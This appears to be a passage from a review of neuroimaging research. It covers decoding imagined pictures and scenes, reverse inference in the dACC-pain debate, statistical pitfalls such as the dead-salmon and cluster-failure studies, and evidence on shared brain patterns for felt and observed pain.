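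MIRAGE's lead on imagined complex pictures is small, and the results come from four people and 18 items, with averaging over repeated trials. Its images also resemble the targets only loosely, with pixel correlations of 0.22 for seen pictures and 0.10 for imagined ones.

An earlier claim of success, by Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima, is harder to assess. In 2024 they reported 75.6% pairwise accuracy for imagined photographs, compared with 50.4% when they reran iCNN, but they scored each method with its own measure of similarity. *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (2025), a reanalysis, raised concerns about circular scoring and selective reporting of repeated runs.

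Zhang and colleagues' review reports that in every study that scored reconstructions of imagined pictures against an image, participants were recalling something they had seen before the session. No study has yet scored reconstructions of pictures that participants invented. The reviewers suggest asking people to imagine new combinations, such as a red circle above a blue square. Researchers could then draw the correct image for comparison without showing it to participants. A new data set, *AVID* (2026), uses sounds to prompt visual imagery.

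Even with a memorised picture, the score compares the output with what the person was asked to imagine, which may not be what they imagined. The person may have remembered only the surfer, while the decoder added a plausible sea and scored higher for it. Some people may not experience an image at all. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Chang and colleagues on aphantasia, the inability to form mental images at will. Decoders using activity in the primary visual cortex could identify what people with aphantasia were trying to imagine as well as they could for other people. But the patterns matched those for seen pictures only in the comparison group. Decoding what someone was trying to imagine therefore doesn't prove that they had a picture in mind.

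### Describing a scene in words

If these systems mostly recover meaning, text may be a better output than a picture, because nobody will mistake it for a copy of what the person saw. For *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) scanned six people for about 17 hours each. They watched 2,180 short silent videos. Online workers had written 20 captions for each video, and a language model converted the captions into features. Horikawa then trained linear regression models to predict these features from activity across the whole brain, and held out 72 of the videos for testing.

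The program starts with a meaningless placeholder and revises it 100 times. In each round it hides some words or inserts gaps, and a second language model proposes words that fit the context. The program then calculates the features of each new version and keeps the versions whose features are closest to those decoded from the scan. It can change any part of a sentence in any round, whereas the story decoder extends a text from left to right.

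For seen videos, the final text was enough to pick the right video out of 100 about half the time, compared with 1% by guessing. Participants also read a cue, closed their eyes and replayed a video from memory. Accuracy for these recalled videos varied between people and reached nearly 40% in the best cases. Both results came from averaging five repetitions, though identifying recalled videos also worked to some extent with a single scan.

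The decoding could rely on the brain's response to reading the cue, which could still be in the blood signal during recall. Text decoded from the reading period was less accurate, and for most participants closer to chance, so reading alone is unlikely to explain the result.

Horikawa also tested whether the second language model was turning a list of things into sensible sentences. Shuffling the words of a description made it worse at identifying the video, so the word order contained information about the scene. When he trained the decoder on captions with shuffled words, the output was incoherent, so the language model does not produce good sentences from any input. But the videos mostly showed ordinary events, so nobody knows whether the method would correctly describe a man biting a dog or change it to a dog biting a man. Horikawa calls the method an interpretive interface, not a literal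 reconstruction of what is in the mind.

Without the voxels in the language network, accuracy was still almost 50% for seen videos and fell only slightly for recalled ones. The rest of the brain therefore contains enough information to describe who is doing what in a scene. But the language network was working normally in all six people, so the result doesn't show that the method would work for someone with damage to these areas.

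### Recovering a picture or selecting a likely one

A good generator makes a recovered picture and a likely guess look equally real, so the difference has to come from controls. Zhang and colleagues propose running the finished decoder on the wrong scan, with everything else unchanged, including the generator's random starting noise:

contribution of the scan = score with the right scan − score with the wrong scan

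The choice of wrong scan affects what the comparison measures. Suppose a decoder of giraffe pictures scores 85% with the right scan, 50% with scans taken while the person viewed unrelated pictures, and 80% with scans taken while they viewed other giraffe pictures. The right scan adds 35 percentage points over the unrelated scans, but 30 come from the category and only five from the particular photograph. If the decoder selected a typical giraffe each time, swapping in the scan for another giraffe picture would make no difference. Even a large difference would not validate every detail in the reconstruction, since it might come from the overall brightness or the animal's position.

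This control works best alongside the tests that Shirakawa and colleagues used. Leaving whole categories out of training shows whether the decoder can go beyond a list of familiar subjects, and testing with plain shapes shows what the generator adds. The recovery check sets an upper limit on how accurate the picture can be. Researchers also need to decide how many images to generate, and how to choose among them, before they see the results.

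Few studies report all of these checks. Zhang and colleagues examined ten studies of imagery decoding, several of which predate the criticism. One fully reported a suitable control to test whether the result depended on the scan, and five partly reported one. None reported a recovery check or measured how closely the test items resembled the training items, although researchers could do both with existing data.

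## From an active region back to a state of mind

Much of the brain-mapping literature relies on reverse inference. A team sees activity in a region that other studies have linked to pain or reward, and concludes that the participants felt pain or reward. Unlike a decoder's output, this conclusion usually can't be checked against a known correct answer.

A long-running argument about the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC) is a good case study because both sides used the same database and published their numbers. The dACC is a strip of cortex on the inner surface of each hemisphere, above the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. It is active in studies of pain, and also of memory, attention, conflict, emotion and reward.

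### Three steps and a missing "only"

Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), wrote the reasoning out in three steps:

1. In this study, region Z was active during task A.
2. In other studies, region Z was active when people supposedly used mental process X.
3. Therefore people doing task A were using process X.

The observation in step 1 can be wrong for statistical reasons discussed later in this section. Step 2 relies on earlier researchers' belief that their tasks engaged the process. But even if both steps are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Rain makes the street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, because someone may have washed it. The argument would be valid if region Z were active *only* during process X, but few regions come close to that.

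Poldrack found the pattern throughout the literature, including in his own papers. One team scanned mother rats, saw more activity in the striatum (a deep structure often linked to reward) during suckling than after cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

He didn't dismiss such inferences. He treated them as evidence whose strength Bayes' rule can measure:

P(X | active) = P(active | X) P(X) / [P(active | X) P(X) + P(active | not X) P(not X)]

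Suppose a region is active in 80% of pain tasks and 40% of other tasks, and one task in ten involves pain. Out of 1,000 tasks, 100 involve pain, and 80 of those activate the region. Of the other 900, 360 activate it. The probability that a task involves pain, given that the region is active, is therefore 80/440, or about 18%. This is higher than the 10% we started with, but far below the 80% that a reader of the pain studies might expect.

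The result depends heavily on the tasks that pain is up against. Suppose that half of the other tasks are demanding ones that activate the region 70% of the time, and half are easy ones that activate it 10% of the time. The average is still 40%, but a researcher who compares pain with only one half gets a very different answer:

| Comparison tasks | Region active in them | Probability of pain, prior 10% | Probability of pain, prior 50% |
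|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding only | 70% | 11% | 53% |
| All | 40% | 18% | 67% |
| Easy only | 10% | 47% | 89% |

An experiment that compares painful heat with lying still can make a region look like a good marker of pain, even if any hard task would also activate it.

Poldrack tried the calculation on real data for Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe whose link to language is one of the most famous pairings of place and function in neuroscience. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, the area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19%) and 199 of 2,353 others (8%). If the odds of language processing start out even, activity in Broca's area raises the probability from 50% to 69%. The odds increase by a factor of 2.3, and by a common convention anything below 3 is weak evidence.

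The factor also depends on the size of the region. It was 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide at the same spot, and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. Researchers can also raise the prior by choosing a task that probably involves the process, or by finding signs of it in behaviour, such as slower responses.

### How Neurosynth connects words to places

People classified each experiment in the 2006 database. Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues automated this step with a tool called Neurosynth, described in *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data* (2011). Neurosynth counts the words in each article. The original version classified an article as being about pain if at least one in every thousand words was "pain". The tool then searches the article's tables for coordinates of peak activity and marks every voxel within 10 millimetres of a peak as active.

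For each voxel and each word, Neurosynth sorts the articles into four groups, according to whether they use the word and whether they report activity there. It uses the four counts to calculate a Z-score and a posterior probability. The Z-score indicates how surprising the association would be if the word and the activity were unrelated. The posterior probability estimates how likely an article is to use the word, given activity at that voxel. Neurosynth sets the prior for every word at 50% in this estimate, so that it treats rare and common words alike.

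The method is crude because it pools all the comparisons in an article, including control conditions, and doesn't distinguish increases in activity from decreases. In the team's check, it captured 84% of the coordinates that people had entered by hand. Its automated map of pain also correlated at 0.84 with one made from studies that people had checked. For broad topics, these flaws seem to have a limited effect on the results.

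The 2011 paper had already used the dACC as a cautionary example. The region was active so often, across so many kinds of study, that activity there might not indicate any particular mental process.

### The case for pain

Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, used the same tool, which by then covered 10,903 studies, and reached the opposite conclusion. They first mapped where activity appears in studies that use each of 21 words, including "pain", "conflict", "working memory" and "salience", and found some reliable activity in the dACC for every word. When they mapped the reverse direction, from activity to word, almost all the associations with the dACC disappeared except those for "pain", "painful" and "noxious".

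They then compared four words at eight evenly spaced points along the region. "Pain" passed their threshold at seven points, "conflict" at one, and "executive" and "salience" at none. At each of those seven points, the Z-score for "pain" was significantly higher than the Z-scores for the other three words. They also searched the several hundred psychological words in the database, and "pain" ranked first at six of the eight points.

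Lieberman and Eisenberger argued that others had missed this because studies that use the label "dACC" report their strongest activity slightly too high, in a neighbouring motor area. They argued that the point the 2011 paper had used for the dACC was also in that area. Some of the functions that people attribute to the dACC may therefore belong to the motor area instead.

They knew that a posterior probability of 82% under Neurosynth's artificial prior does not mean an 82% chance of pain. They ran their statistics on the Z-scores instead, which they considered less prone to inflation when a word appears in few studies.

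### The case against

Yarkoni (2015), who created Neurosynth, mainly criticizes that choice in *Still not selective*. He points out that a Z-score measures confidence that an association exists, not its strength. If the database had four times as many studies and every proportion stayed the same, the Z-scores would double, but the probability of pain given activity would not change.

To get that probability, a researcher has to pick a prior, and the choice matters more than the brain data. "Pain" appears in about 3.5% of the studies. If the website's 50% prior gives a posterior of 85%, a figure Yarkoni uses for the dACC, then activity multiplies the odds of pain by 85/15, or about 5.7. With a 3.5% prior, the same evidence gives a posterior of only 17%. In Yarkoni's own maps with the realistic prior, the probability of pain was at or below 10% in most of the dACC. "Motor" appears in about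 18% of studies, and it was more probable than "pain" throughout the region, even though its Z-scores were lower in most of it.

Nobody knows the right prior, however. The 3.5% reflects how often researchers study and write about pain, not how often people feel it, and a 50% prior is no more realistic. The sensible prior for a given experiment depends on what is happening to the participant. If the task involves only looking at pictures, even a strong pain-related activation should hardly raise the estimated probability that the participant is in pain.

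In 2016, Wager, Atlas and eight colleagues, including Poldrack and Yarkoni, published a formal reply, *Pain in the ACC?*. They read titles and abstracts instead of counting words. They took one of the seven points that Lieberman and Eisenberger had called selective for pain, which avoids any argument about mislabelled anatomy, and found 647 studies with activity within 8 millimetres of it. They classified the first 240 by topic: 12% were about pain, half were about some kind of cognition, and 20% were about social or emotional processes. A later review, *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, lists the figures for narrower topics, including 19% for attention, 12% each for emotion and memory, and 8% for language.

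Lieberman and Eisenberger were right that activity at this point is associated with pain. If 3.5% of all studies involve pain, and 12% of those reporting activity near this point do, then activity there makes pain about three times as likely. This ratio is rough, because one figure comes from counting words and the other from reading abstracts. But someone who inferred pain from activity at this point would be wrong 88% of the time.

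Part of the disagreement was over the word "selective". In their response to Yarkoni, Lieberman and Eisenberger said they had meant it in a weak sense, that pain activates the region more reliably than the other processes of interest do, rather than in the strong sense that pain and only pain activates it. A region that responded to 80% of pain tasks and 75% of conflict tasks would be selective in the weak sense, but activity there would be almost no help in telling which kind of task someone was doing.

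The weak sense also can't support the conclusions the two researchers wanted to draw about the region. Yarkoni recalls that in 2003 they saw dACC activity in people who felt socially rejected and inferred that rejection shares mechanisms with physical pain. In 2015 they went further and speculated that the dACC monitors threats to survival in general, including hunger, thirst and rejection. Wager and colleagues objected that this is hard to reconcile with selectivity for pain, and that finer activity patterns within the dACC differ between pain and rejection. Single-cell recordings also show that only a small minority of dACC neurons respond to pain. Wager and colleagues saw little sense in looking for one word to describe all of the region's estimated 550 million neurons.

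Researchers have not established what, if anything, those neurons have in common. One proposal is that the region helps people choose a response when they face harm or error. In a 2025 conference abstract, *Neural Mechanisms of Adaptive Control in the Anterior Mid-Cingulate Cortex*, Yao, Liu and colleagues tested this proposal by scanning 23 adults during threat, mental conflict and painful heat. They still described the evidence as limited.

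### When the inference is sound

Inferring a state of mind from brain activity works much better with a more selective marker. The neurologic pain signature is a multivariate pattern, a fixed set of weights for voxels across the brain, and the weighted sum of a person's activity gives a pain score. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* reports a test of the signature on 18 studies with 15 people each. It detected pain in 73% of the people in the six pain studies and falsely indicated pain in 8% of those in the other twelve.

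A positive result raises the probability of pain from 10% to 50%, compared with 18% for the imaginary region above, or from 50% to 90% if the prior is higher. The twelve control studies involved only mental control or negative emotion, so the 8% false positive rate might be higher for itching or breathlessness.

A reverse inference is sound when researchers have measured how often the marker appears with and without the mental state, the comparison includes the realistic alternatives, and the prior suits the situation. A well-tested decoder meets these conditions for the tasks in its test set. Most reverse inferences in published papers are much less formal. Researchers find activity in an unexpected region and explain it in the discussion section by citing other studies that found activity there. Standard software does not prevent this practice, and it continues.

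### The salmon's 16 voxels

All of this assumes that the region really was active. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues showed how easily an analysis can find activity where there is none. They put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the data through ordinary software. The analysis found 16 of 8,064 voxels significantly more active during the photographs than during rest, including a cluster in the brain cavity.

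The threshold was p < 0.001, which means that a voxel with no real effect passes one time in a thousand. That sounds strict, but 8,064 tests at that rate produce about eight false positives on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be:

1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁶⁴ = 99.97%

In a typical human scan with 130,000 voxels, the expected number of false positives is 130. Noise in neighbouring voxels is correlated, so false positives tend to clump and look like a region of real activity. Bennett had expected some in the fish, but he wrote in a blog post, reprinted in Stanford Law School's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis* (2009), that "it was where the false positives occurred that really floored me".

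The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive in the salmon below 5%, each voxel would have to reach p < 0.05/8,064, or about 0.000006. This threshold can hide real but modest effects. A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass. If 200 voxels pass at a rate of 5%, about ten may be false. Bennett and colleagues found no active voxels in the salmon when they controlled either the chance of any false positive or the false discovery rate, even at a lenient 25%.

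Researchers now routinely correct for multiple comparisons in whole-brain studies, so this fault is largely fixed. The fish is famous enough that a paper about explaining AI models is named after it.

### Clusters that were too easy to find

A correction works only if its assumptions hold. Many studies test clusters of voxels instead of single voxels. The software first keeps all voxels above a preliminary threshold, then checks whether any cluster of them is larger than noise would produce. Calculating how large noise clusters get requires a model of how similar the noise is in neighbouring voxels.

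Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested that model on scans of 499 healthy people at rest. They assigned made-up task timings to the scans and ran three million group analyses on random subsets. Since there was no task, every positive result was false, and a method with a nominal 5% error rate should have produced one in about 5% of analyses. The standard voxel-by-voxel corrections stayed below that rate, but the cluster methods in the three leading software packages exceeded it, with false positives in up to 70% of analyses in the worst cases. Real noise stays correlated over longer distances than the software assumed, so large clusters appear by chance more often.

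The 70% false-positive rate applies to analyses where there is no real effect, so headlines announcing that decades of brain research might be invalid went too far. As Discover (2016) explained, if most studies look for effects that exist, only a minority of their positive results will be false. Suppose 80 out of 100 studies look for a real effect and find it, and 70% of the other 20 find a false one. Then 14 of the 94 positive results are false, or 15%. Nichols himself asked the journal to correct the wording behind the headlines.

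Permutation tests were already available as a remedy. They estimate how large noise clumps get without relying on a model of the noise, using the same kind of shuffling as chance-level checks on decoders. A stricter preliminary threshold, p < 0.001 instead of 0.01, also removes much of the problem. Both methods are now common, but the older results are still in the literature, and databases such as Neurosynth include their coordinates.

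### Seventy teams, one data set

Even with valid statistics, an fMRI analysis involves dozens of reasonable choices, such as how much to blur the images and how to correct for head movement. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer et al., 2020), 70 teams received the same scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses about which regions would respond to gains and losses, but no two teams analysed the data in the same way.

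On one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported a significant result, and on three others about 6% did. On the remaining five, between 21% and 37% did. If only one team had studied one of those five, as normally happens, the published answer would have depended on who did the analysis.

The teams disagreed less than their conclusions suggest, because most of their brain maps were similar before they applied a threshold. Much of the conflict arose when they turned these similar maps into a yes or no for a named region. Sharing the full maps therefore helps, as does committing to an analysis before seeing the data, or running several and reporting them all. Many laboratories now use shared software that standardises the early steps. But these practices are voluntary, and a typical paper still reports the result of only one analysis.

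### Differences between people

Studies that link brain differences to traits, such as intelligence or symptoms of mental illness, also have to detect very weak correlations. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek et al., 2022) combined three large data sets with about 50,000 people in total. The typical correlation between a brain measure and a trait was 0.01. The strongest 1% exceeded 0.06, and the largest that replicated was 0.16, which accounts for under 3% of the variation between people.

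At the time, the typical imaging study had about 25 participants. With 25 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant at p < 0.05, so a study of that size can report a true correlation of 0.16 as significant only if it overestimates it about two and a half times. Detecting a correlation of 0.16 four times out of five takes about 300 people, and detecting one of 0.06 takes about 2,200, before any correction for testing many brain measures.

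Critics replied that thousands of participants aren't always necessary. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) showed that a few hundred can be enough for models combining many brain measures to predict some traits better than chance in new people, though the predictions can still be weak. Ooi and colleagues (2025) found that longer scans partly make up for fewer participants, and that about 30 minutes per person was usually the most cost-effective. Large shared data sets have made adequate samples much easier to get, but a laboratory that wants to use its own task often can't afford to scan enough people.

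Sample size becomes a serious concern when researchers study why one person differs from another, for example by correlating scores on an empathy questionnaire with activity in a single region. A small sample doesn't count against studies that compare conditions within the same person, such as the one behind the Texas story decoder, which needed only three participants.

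## The search for empathy in the brain

Most attempts to locate empathy compare brain activity when people feel pain with activity when they see someone else in pain. Both conditions activate parts of the cingulate cortex and of the insula, an area of cortex tucked beneath the side of the brain. One popular explanation is that people understand another person's pain by partly re-creating it in themselves. But the scans also fit several other explanations, and experiments designed to distinguish among all of these have given conflicting results.

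### What counts as empathy

Researchers define empathy in different ways. *Is Empathy for Pain Unique in Its Neural Correlates?* (Timmers, Park and colleagues, 2018) lists three components on which there is some agreement: understanding what another person feels, sharing the feeling, and knowing that the feeling came from the other person. Some researchers add a fourth, caring about the person and wanting to help.

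The components of empathy can occur separately. A con artist may understand a victim's fear without sharing it or caring about it. A baby who cries because another baby is crying shares the distress but may not know whose distress it is. A paramedic can care about an injured driver without feeling any of the pain.

A brain map shows only the components that a task calls on. Kranewitter and Schurz (2025), in *A Quantitative Review of Brain Activation Maps*, updated an analysis that had pooled the studies for each type of task into one map and then let an algorithm group similar maps. It covered both empathy and mentalizing, which means working out what other people think, want or feel. Three groups emerged:

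| Tasks | Studies | Largest areas of activity |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about false beliefs, judging personality, playing strategic games | 57 | Medial prefrontal cortex, temporoparietal cortex, precuneus |
| Watching or sharing pain and emotions, reading mental states from people's eyes | 73 | Insula, inferior frontal cortex, supplementary motor area |
| Judging emotions in context, reasoning about intentions, watching animated shapes interact | 58 | Mostly the areas in the first row, with some frontal areas from the second |

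Researchers who think of empathy as understanding will tend to find it where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, while those who think of it as sharing will tend to find it in the insula. Instructions can also change which areas are active within a single experiment. In *What Are You Feeling?*, participants thought about either how intense another person's pain was or how unpleasant it was. Activity in the part of the cortex that processes touch increased when they thought about intensity.

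### The experiment with couples

The most influential study is *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (2004), by Tania Singer and colleagues at University College London. innovations-report's *Feeling empathy for a loved-one* describes the set-up. The team scanned the women from 16 couples. An electrode on the back of the hand delivered painful shocks to either the woman or her partner, who was in the same room. She could see both their hands in a mirror, and coloured flashes on a screen indicated whether to expect a painful shock.

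The woman's own shocks and the signal that her partner was getting one both activated the front of the insula on each side, the front of the anterior cingulate cortex, the brainstem and the cerebellum. Only her own shocks activated the back of the insula, the areas for touch and movement, and a part of the cingulate farther back. Singer and colleagues thought the shared regions register how unpleasant pain is, and the others register its location and strength. They concluded that empathy for pain involves the emotional but not the sensory part of pain.

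Testing couples made the experiment more realistic than using photographs of strangers would have. But the conclusion depends on reverse inference, and the front of the insula is active in many tasks that have nothing to do with unpleasant feelings. According to the account on innovations-report, the same regions also become active when people anticipate pain. A signal that a loved one is being hurt could cause alarm without re-creating any pain.

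Women with higher empathy scores had more activity in the shared regions, which seems to support the team's interpretation. But with only 16 people, a correlation had to reach about 0.50 to be significant, so the one they found may well be an overestimate.

### What later experiments have in common

The overlap itself has held up well. *Shared and distinct functional networks for empathy and pain processing* (Fallon, Roberts and Stancak, 2020) compared 39 experiments on observed pain (1,112 participants) with 180 on felt pain. Both activated the front of the insula, the mid-cingulate cortex (roughly the region others call the dACC), and some frontal and touch-related areas. Felt pain was more likely to activate the back of the insula, while observed pain was more likely to activate visual areas and the supramarginal gyrus, in the parietal lobe.

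If the shared regions were specific to pain, empathy for other feelings should activate different ones. Timmers and colleagues tested this by pooling 128 studies. Empathy for pain and empathy for other negative feelings both activated the left front insula, the left mid-cingulate cortex, the thalamus and the amygdala. Empathy for pain also activated more of the mid-cingulate cortex and the middle of the insula, while no region responded more to the other feelings. Most of the network is therefore not specific to empathy for pain, though the middle of the insula may be.

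The choice of pictures also affected the results. Studies that showed injuries, such as a needle entering a hand, produced 23 clusters of consistent activity, while studies that showed pained faces produced only four. Part of this gap may be statistical, since the analysis had 48 comparisons with injuries and only 22 with faces.

### How one voxel can respond to two kinds of pain

If 50,000 neurons in a voxel respond only to felt pain and another 50,000 respond only to observed pain, the voxel will still be active in both conditions. Researchers also usually blur the scans before looking for active regions, which can make neighbouring responses overlap.

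Multivariate patterns give a stricter test than maps of overlapping activity. Researchers fit a set of weights that predicts felt pain, as in the neurologic pain signature, then apply the same weights to scans of people observing pain. Suppose felt pain raises one voxel by four units and its neighbour by one, and observed pain raises both by three. An overlap map would mark both voxels as shared. But with weights of +1 for the first voxel and −1 for the second, the weighted sum is 3 for felt pain and 0 for observed pain.

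The test can mislead in both directions. A pattern may carry over from felt to observed pain because both grab attention, and so have little to do with pain itself. It may also fail to carry over even when the two share something. In the example, the weights cancel out any change that affects both voxels equally, so they would miss a general state of alarm that raised activity equally everywhere. Researchers therefore need control conditions that are just as unpleasant or exciting but not painful, and they should not take a failed test as proof that felt and observed pain have nothing in common.

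### Separate patterns for felt and observed pain

Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016) ran such a test with 28 people in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*. In one part, participants felt heat of 46, 47 or 48°C on the forearm or foot. In the other, they looked at pictures of injured hands and feet and imagined that the injuries were happening to them. They rated how intense the pain was after every trial, and the average ratings were similar in both parts.

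The team used the neurologic pain signature for felt pain and trained a new signature for observed pain, always testing the new one on a person whose data they had left out of the training. The table shows how often each signature gave a higher score to the more painful of two conditions (chance is 50%).

| Signature | High or low felt pain | High or low observed pain |
|---|---|---|
| Felt pain | 100% | 32% |
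| Observed pain | 64% | 100% |

Each signature worked perfectly for its own kind of pain but did not do significantly better than chance on the other. The felt-pain signature relied on the insula, the dACC and a touch-related area, while the observed-pain signature relied on the amygdala and areas involved in mentalizing. Across the brain, the correlation between their weights was −0.03.

Krishnan and colleagues then looked only at the front of the insula and the dACC, where the two kinds of pain produced overlapping activity, as in earlier studies. The weights of the two signatures were negatively correlated there, at −0.31 and −0.41. The team also trained new patterns within each region on one kind of pain, and these could not predict the other. But in the dACC, the new pattern for observed pain was only 57% accurate even on observed pain, no better than chance, so its failure to predict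 the other kind isn't informative.

The main result is strong evidence that seeing someone in pain does not produce a fainter copy of the whole response to felt pain, but it is weaker evidence against a small shared part. With 28 people, accuracy has to reach 71% to be statistically significant, so a signature with a true accuracy of 70% would fall below that threshold nearly half the time. Krishnan and colleagues also acknowledge that their method was not the most sensitive way to look for shared patterns.

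### A pattern common to injured limbs and pained faces

In *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2020) used a much larger sample of 238 people, who simply looked at pictures in the scanner. Some pictures showed limbs being injured and others showed faces in pain, each set with harmless pictures for comparison. The researchers trained one pattern on the limbs and another on the faces, then tested each on the other set. To check whether the patterns were only detecting strong emotion, they also used unpleasant pictures that did not show pain.

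| Pattern trained on | Painful or harmless limbs | Pained or neutral faces | Unpleasant or neutral pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limbs | 96% | 69% | 58% |
| Faces | 78% | 88% | 61% |
| Unpleasant pictures | 70% | 61% | 86% (a different way of scoring) |

The pattern trained on limbs also worked on faces, and vice versa, so the brain's response to others' pain doesn't depend entirely on the type of picture. But general unpleasantness seems to account for a good part of this overlap. When tested on limbs, the pattern trained on faces beat chance by 28 percentage points, and the pattern trained on unpleasant pictures unrelated to pain beat it by 20.

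Emotion can't be the whole explanation, though. Separate groups of volunteers rated how arousing the pictures were, and the gap between unpleasant and neutral pictures was the same as the gap between pictures of painful and harmless limbs, 3.1 points on a nine-point scale. A pattern that detected only arousal should have worked about equally well on both sets, but the pattern trained on limbs scored 96% on the limb pictures and 58% on the unpleasant and neutral ones.

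Zhou and colleagues found the clearest common response in the middle of the insula, where the weights for limbs and faces had a correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.17 across the brain. Patterns from this area alone could not be used to distinguish unpleasant pictures from neutral ones, but they were only 60–71% accurate for pain, so other areas must be involved too.

The team then combined limbs and faces into one general pattern and applied it to scans of other people feeling painful heat. The pattern distinguished high from low heat 94% of the time and medium from low heat 82% of the time. This seems to contradict Krishnan and colleagues, whose signature for observed pain could not distinguish levels of felt pain. The two signatures are almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04).

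Differences between the tasks may explain this. Krishnan and colleagues showed only painful pictures and asked people to imagine and rate the pain, so their signature had to pick up differences in how bad an injury seemed. Zhou and colleagues compared painful pictures with harmless ones and didn't ask people to judge them. Both teams called the result a pattern for vicarious pain (a response to pain in others), but they may have measured different components of empathy.

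### Testing the signatures on new people

Li, Racey and colleagues (2024), in *Can the neural representation of physical pain predict empathy for pain*, applied all three signatures to three other data sets, in which people had looked at pictures of hands and feet in painful or harmless situations. The table shows whether each signature distinguished the two kinds of picture.

| People | Task | Felt-pain signature | Krishnan and colleagues' signature | Zhou and colleagues' signature |
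|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Rate any pain felt in one's own body | Yes | No | Yes |
| 71 | Decide whether the picture shows pain | No | Only when people imagined themselves in the picture (61%) | Yes |
| 64 | Just look | Yes | No | No |

No signature worked on every data set. The one from Krishnan and colleagues succeeded only when the instructions were similar to those in its original experiment, so Li and colleagues suggest that it may detect the effort of taking a perspective more than a response to pain. But a similar task didn't guarantee success, since the signature that Zhou and colleagues trained on people who were just looking failed on the data set with the same task.

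Surprisingly, the signature for felt pain responded to pictures even though nobody in these experiments was being hurt. This may be because of who took part. As many as a quarter of people report feeling some pain when they see others in pain, typically about 3 on a scale of 10. In two of the data sets, the researchers had identified these people with a questionnaire. The felt-pain signature scored higher for painful pictures in 45 of 57 of them (79%), but in only 25 of 43 other people (58%). An experiment that averages over everyone could miss a shared response that is strong in a minority.

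*Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (Li, Racey and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory, followed this up with real shocks. Participants received shocks to the hand or foot, or saw a signal that the experimenter was receiving one. The experimenter was only pretending, but most participants tended to believe the shocks were real. Classifiers using activity in pain-related regions were worse at telling the participant's own trials from the experimenter's in people who feel others' pain. This fits the idea that these people separate self and other less sharply.

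The evidence for a shared pain pattern was harder to interpret. Classifiers trained on participants' own pain could detect the experimenter's supposed pain above chance in the mid-cingulate cortex and the right insula. Classifiers trained on the experimenter's pain could detect participants' own pain in every region tested, even though they performed at chance on the experimenter's pain itself. This might be because real shocks produce a much stronger signal. But lightning bolts on the screen also showed the strength of each shock, and they looked the same whoever received it. The shared pattern may therefore include the response to a threatening symbol.

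### Placebos, brain damage and single neurons

To find out whether empathy depends on the system for felt pain, researchers have to intervene in that system and see whether empathy changes.

In 2015, Markus Rütgen and colleagues used placebos to study empathy for pain. A fake painkiller often reduces a person's own pain, and if it also reduces their response to someone else's pain, the two responses probably depend on something in common. Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, write that placebos have consistently reduced both the ratings and the brain activity for felt and empathic pain. As the title indicates, they also found shared effects with naltrexone, a drug that blocks the receptors for opioids, including the body's own.

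Not every study has found this effect. In *ERP Indicators of Self-Pain and Other Pain Reductions due to Placebo Analgesia*, a placebo again reduced people's own pain but not how much pain they attributed to others, though they rated the other person's experience as slightly less unpleasant. Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021), in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, used lifelike pictures and found no reduction specific to the brain's system for touch and bodily sensation. These results better fit the idea that people's own pain and their empathy for pain are linked through unpleasantness than through the sensation of pain. Braunstein and colleagues say the mechanism is unclear, and a placebo could simply make people calmer about everything, including other people's injuries.

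Studies of people with brain damage can test the role of a specific region. *A Neural Model of Empathic States in Attachment-Based Psychotherapy* cites work by Xiaosi Gu and colleagues on people with brain lesions as evidence that the front of the insula is crucial for empathy. If this region supports empathy by re-creating pain, damage there should also affect people's own pain, but the evidence is mixed. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes someone who was still emotionally aware of pain despite damage to the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala on both sides of the brain. Some studies of people with insula damage on one side report reduced sensitivity to pain, while others report increased sensitivity. One early report described six stroke patients who felt pain without being distressed by it, but their damage often extended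 beyond the insula and nobody has replicated the finding.

These cases cast doubt on whether the insula is necessary for feeling pain, even if it is important for empathy. But they involve different patients with different injuries. A better test would measure the same people's responses to their own pain, to other people's pain and to another emotion in others.

Li and colleagues cite research showing that people born unable to feel pain, a condition called congenital insensitivity to pain, greatly underestimate others' pain when there are no emotional cues. Having felt pain therefore seems to help people judge how much an injury hurts, but emotional cues may provide another way to judge it.

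Electrodes can show whether the same cells respond to felt and observed pain. *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations* describes recordings from neurological patients in which neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex responded both to a painful stimulus and to the sight of someone else receiving it. This is the most direct evidence that felt and observed pain involve some of the same neurons. It doesn't show that the cells represent pain, because they might respond to anything alarming. Zhou and colleagues cite studies in which electrically stimulating the middle of the insula caused painful sensations. That supports a role for the insula in felt pain, but the patients weren't judging anyone else's pain.

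### A finer map of the insula

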